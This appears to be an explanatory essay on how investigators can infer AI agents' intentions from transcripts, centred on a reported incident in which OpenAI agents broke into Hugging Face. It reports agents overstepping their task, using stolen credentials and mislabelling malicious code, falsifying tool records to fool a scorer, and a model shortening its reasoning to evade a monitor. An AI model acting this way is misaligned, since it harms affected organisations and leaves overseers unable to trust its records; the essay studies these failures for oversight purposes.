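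Greenblatt thinks the agents' use of natural language made the incident easier to understand, but that this may not last, because future models may do most or all of their reasoning in their activations. If these agents had reasoned that way, investigators could still have established from the commands that hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, but they would have had far less evidence of whether the agents knew it was wrong, whom they were trying to fool, and whether any of them had thought of stopping.

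### When the record of an action is false

Wijk and colleagues found that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had managed to have a command or result recorded that differed from what had really happened. Investigators normally treat tool calls as hard evidence and reasoning as the part that might mislead, but in these transcripts the record of tool calls was itself misleading.

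All the cases they found were small, easily spotted tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but appeared to print another. They found no sign that an agent had used the method on a large scale or rewritten earlier parts of its transcript. But they can't rule out more skilful falsification, which would be harder to detect. They learned about the false records only on their third visit, after an earlier search for deception had missed them.

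An investigator who saw only the false records might reasonably conclude that the agents were hiding their misconduct from OpenAI's staff. But in their chains of thought, the agents consistently explained the tampering as a way to fool the automated scorer. They showed little interest in disguising this reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but one of their guesses is that training had taught the models not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it.

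This was fortunate for the investigators, but they can't count on it happening again. Cotra writes that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky and could easily have done more if they had wanted to fool people. A developer can detect false tool records by keeping a second log on a system the agent can't reach and comparing the two. It can't check the model's written reasoning this way, because it has no independent record of what the model was thinking.

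### Why Astra writes less when watched

GPT-6 Astra is a harder case because the evidence is an absence of text. OpenAI found that Astra can shorten its chain of thought when told a monitor is reading it, and that it does so disproportionately when misbehaving.

One reading is that Astra knows the act is wrong. To write less mainly when it is misbehaving, the model has to distinguish, in some sense, acts a monitor would object to from other acts. If it wrote less on every monitored task, this could be a general reaction to being monitored. Courts similarly treat people's attempts at concealment as evidence that they knew they were guilty.

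A model can know what a monitor will flag without knowing what is wrong, just as a driver can learn where the speed cameras are and slow down for them without seeing anything wrong with speeding.

Astra could also have learned to be cautious without any plan. Its training text probably included many discussions of AI companies reading chains of thought. Training on graded answers could have spilled over into its reasoning and added to this caution. A model with this history might write less whenever a sensitive subject and a monitor appear together.

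A third possibility is that the model was following instructions. OpenAI says its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and obeying such an instruction is stronger evidence of ability than of inclination. Instructions can't be the whole explanation, because in some cases Astra tried to evade the monitor after only learning that it existed. But a prompt that sets up a harmful task and mentions a monitor might still work as a hint to evade it.

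Researchers could separate these readings by giving the model two kinds of task. One would look bad but be permitted, such as breaking into a company's computers at the company's request. The other would look ordinary but break a rule the model had been given, such as editing a file it had been told to leave alone. If Astra is silent because it is cautious about certain subjects, it should write less on the first task. If it is silent because it knows it is doing something forbidden, it should write less on the second. To rule out obedience as the explanation, the prompts would have to mention the monitor without asking the model to avoid it.

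### Stated plans and telling actions

A written plan is the best evidence of intention a transcript can contain, especially if the model writes it before acting and then carries it out. One agent in the Hugging Face attack acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is strong evidence that it knew the limits of its task and chose to exceed them.

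A model's stated reasoning is weaker evidence of why it made a choice than of what it planned to do. People often find a respectable reason for something they already want to do, and models may do the same. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of the evaluation company Apollo Research, discusses research in which a model's chain of thought contains more motivated reasoning, and becomes better at fooling a monitor, as its real incentives move away from its stated values. An investigator should therefore give more weight to the parts of a plan that later actions confirm, such as a target or a method, than to the model's justification for it.

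Sometimes a model's actions show a plan that it never wrote down. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and described the code as temporary network diagnostics. A false description is useful only if someone might read it. This one is therefore good evidence that the agent wanted the code to escape notice, whatever its thinking contained, but it doesn't show the agent's larger goal.

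How much an action reveals about an agent's intentions depends on how often an honest agent would do the same thing. Honest programmers rarely label an attack as diagnostics, but they sometimes change the expected value in a test, so the late-fee agent's edit is much weaker evidence of a wish to cheat.

### Why silence is weak evidence of innocence

Wijk and colleagues found that agents very rarely wrote about hiding from humans. This is mildly reassuring, but it would be more reassuring if we knew that agents that intend to hide usually write about it.

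Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and 100 of them, or 1%, are sabotaging their work. A monitor reads every agent's chain of thought. It finds incriminating reasoning from 60 of the 100 saboteurs. It also finds reasoning that looks incriminating from 99 of the 9,900 honest agents, or 1%.

If the monitor finds incriminating text, the chance of sabotage rises from 1% to 60/(60 + 99), or 38%. If it finds nothing, the agent is one of the 40 saboteurs or 9,801 honest agents it didn't flag, so the chance only falls from 1% to 40/9,841, or 0.41%.

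In general, Bayes' rule gives

odds of sabotage after silence = odds before × P(silence if sabotaging) / P(silence if honest)

Here that is 1/99 × 0.40/0.99, or about 1 to 245. Nearly all honest agents are silent, so the result depends mainly on how often saboteurs are silent. The next table varies only that rate.

| Saboteurs out of 100 whose thinking gives them away | Chance of sabotage if the monitor finds something | Chance of sabotage if it finds nothing |
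|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50% | 0.01% |
| 60 | 38% | 0.41% |
| 10 | 9% | 0.91% |

The top row shows the case a developer would hope for, in which sabotage requires long written reasoning about the sabotage itself. A transcript without such reasoning is then excellent evidence of innocence. In the bottom row, the agents can do the incriminating reasoning without writing it down, so its absence from the transcript barely changes the estimated chance of sabotage. As models get better at silent reasoning, a developer's situation shifts from the top row toward the bottom one. The developer might not notice, because a drop in alarms looks like an improvement.

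An empty thinking block can even be evidence of sabotage if honest agents rarely leave theirs empty. Suppose that 30 of the 100 saboteurs leave the block empty, and 5% of the honest agents do so on the same tasks. An agent with an empty block then has a 30/(30 + 495), or 5.7%, chance of being a saboteur, nearly six times the starting 1%. So a monitor could treat Astra's disproportionately short thinking as a warning sign. This would work only while honest agents still write at normal length, and more capable models tend to write less on all tasks.

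### Evidence from outside the written reasoning

When a model's writing doesn't make clear what it intended, investigators can look at its activations, ask it, or test it in other situations. *Loss of Oversight*, an interview study by Taylor and colleagues, assesses how well developed each method is.

Activations are the most direct alternative to the transcript, since they exist whether or not the model writes anything. Probes, the simplest tools for reading them, are starting to appear in some commercial systems. More advanced methods remain experimental, and Taylor and colleagues judge them unready for broad use where safety depends on them. Intentions are also harder to read than multiple-choice answers. To train a probe to detect sabotage, researchers need examples of known sabotage, and these usually come from models they told to sabotage, so the probe may learn to recognise the instruction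 instead of the sabotage.

Developers can also train a model to report on its own conduct after a task, including any rules it broke, in what researchers call a confession. Taylor and colleagues describe most such training as early-stage, although many of the experts they interviewed thought that with enough work it could become a central part of oversight. The main weakness is that honesty in training may not generalise. Developers can reward an honest confession only when they already know what the model did, but they most need confessions about what they don't know. A model may learn to report only the faults that developers can check. It may also be unaware of a fault, and Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, says such cases are usually much harder to catch.

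Testing a model in many different situations is the most established way to infer its intentions. If an agent deletes evidence only when it believes nobody can recover it, that pattern is informative even if the agent never explains itself. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated versions of internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for GPT-5.6 Sol. It later added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

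A model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. Taylor and colleagues report that this already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. OpenAI looks for signs of it by counting how often a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or monitored. OpenAI acknowledges that this count covers only what the model writes down. If models stopped writing their reasoning, developers would lose some of their ability to judge whether a test is valid.

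These methods work best together, as long as they fail for different reasons. If two pieces of evidence each raise the odds of sabotage tenfold, together they raise them a hundredfold only if they are independent. A probe trained on cases flagged by a chain-of-thought monitor would probably miss many of the saboteurs that the monitor misses.

### Legal responsibility for unreadable systems

Unreadable reasoning would make it harder to hold anyone legally responsible for what an AI agent does. An agent can't be sued or sent to prison, so a court has to decide whether the company that built it or the customer that used it is responsible. The decision often depends on what the company knew, what it should have foreseen, and what caused the harm.

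Suppose an agent wipes a hospital's appointment records. If it wrote that deleting them was the quickest way to clear an error, and had written similar things in earlier tests, the hospital could argue that the developer had been warned. If the agent wrote down no reasoning, the developer could call the deletion a freak malfunction. The hospital would then need experts to reconstruct the cause from the agent's neural network, using methods that aren't ready for that.

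The best objection is that the law doesn't always need to know what anyone was thinking. Under strict liability, which many countries apply to some defective products and dangerous activities, a company can be responsible for harm it neither intended nor carelessly caused. Legislators could extend this to AI agents, or require developers of unreadable systems to prove that they took adequate precautions. Either rule would help the hospital get compensation, and the second might encourage developers to keep reasoning readable. But before letting the agent back into use, a regulator would need to know whether the deletion was an accident or part of something the agent was likely to do again, and neither rule would reveal that.

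Readable reasoning is also of little use to a court that can't obtain it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held the transcripts, decided how much the public could see, and had already shut down the main model. If a law required developers to preserve the raw reasoning and a working copy of the model after a serious incident, independent investigators could check the developer's account and run the tests that METR couldn't.
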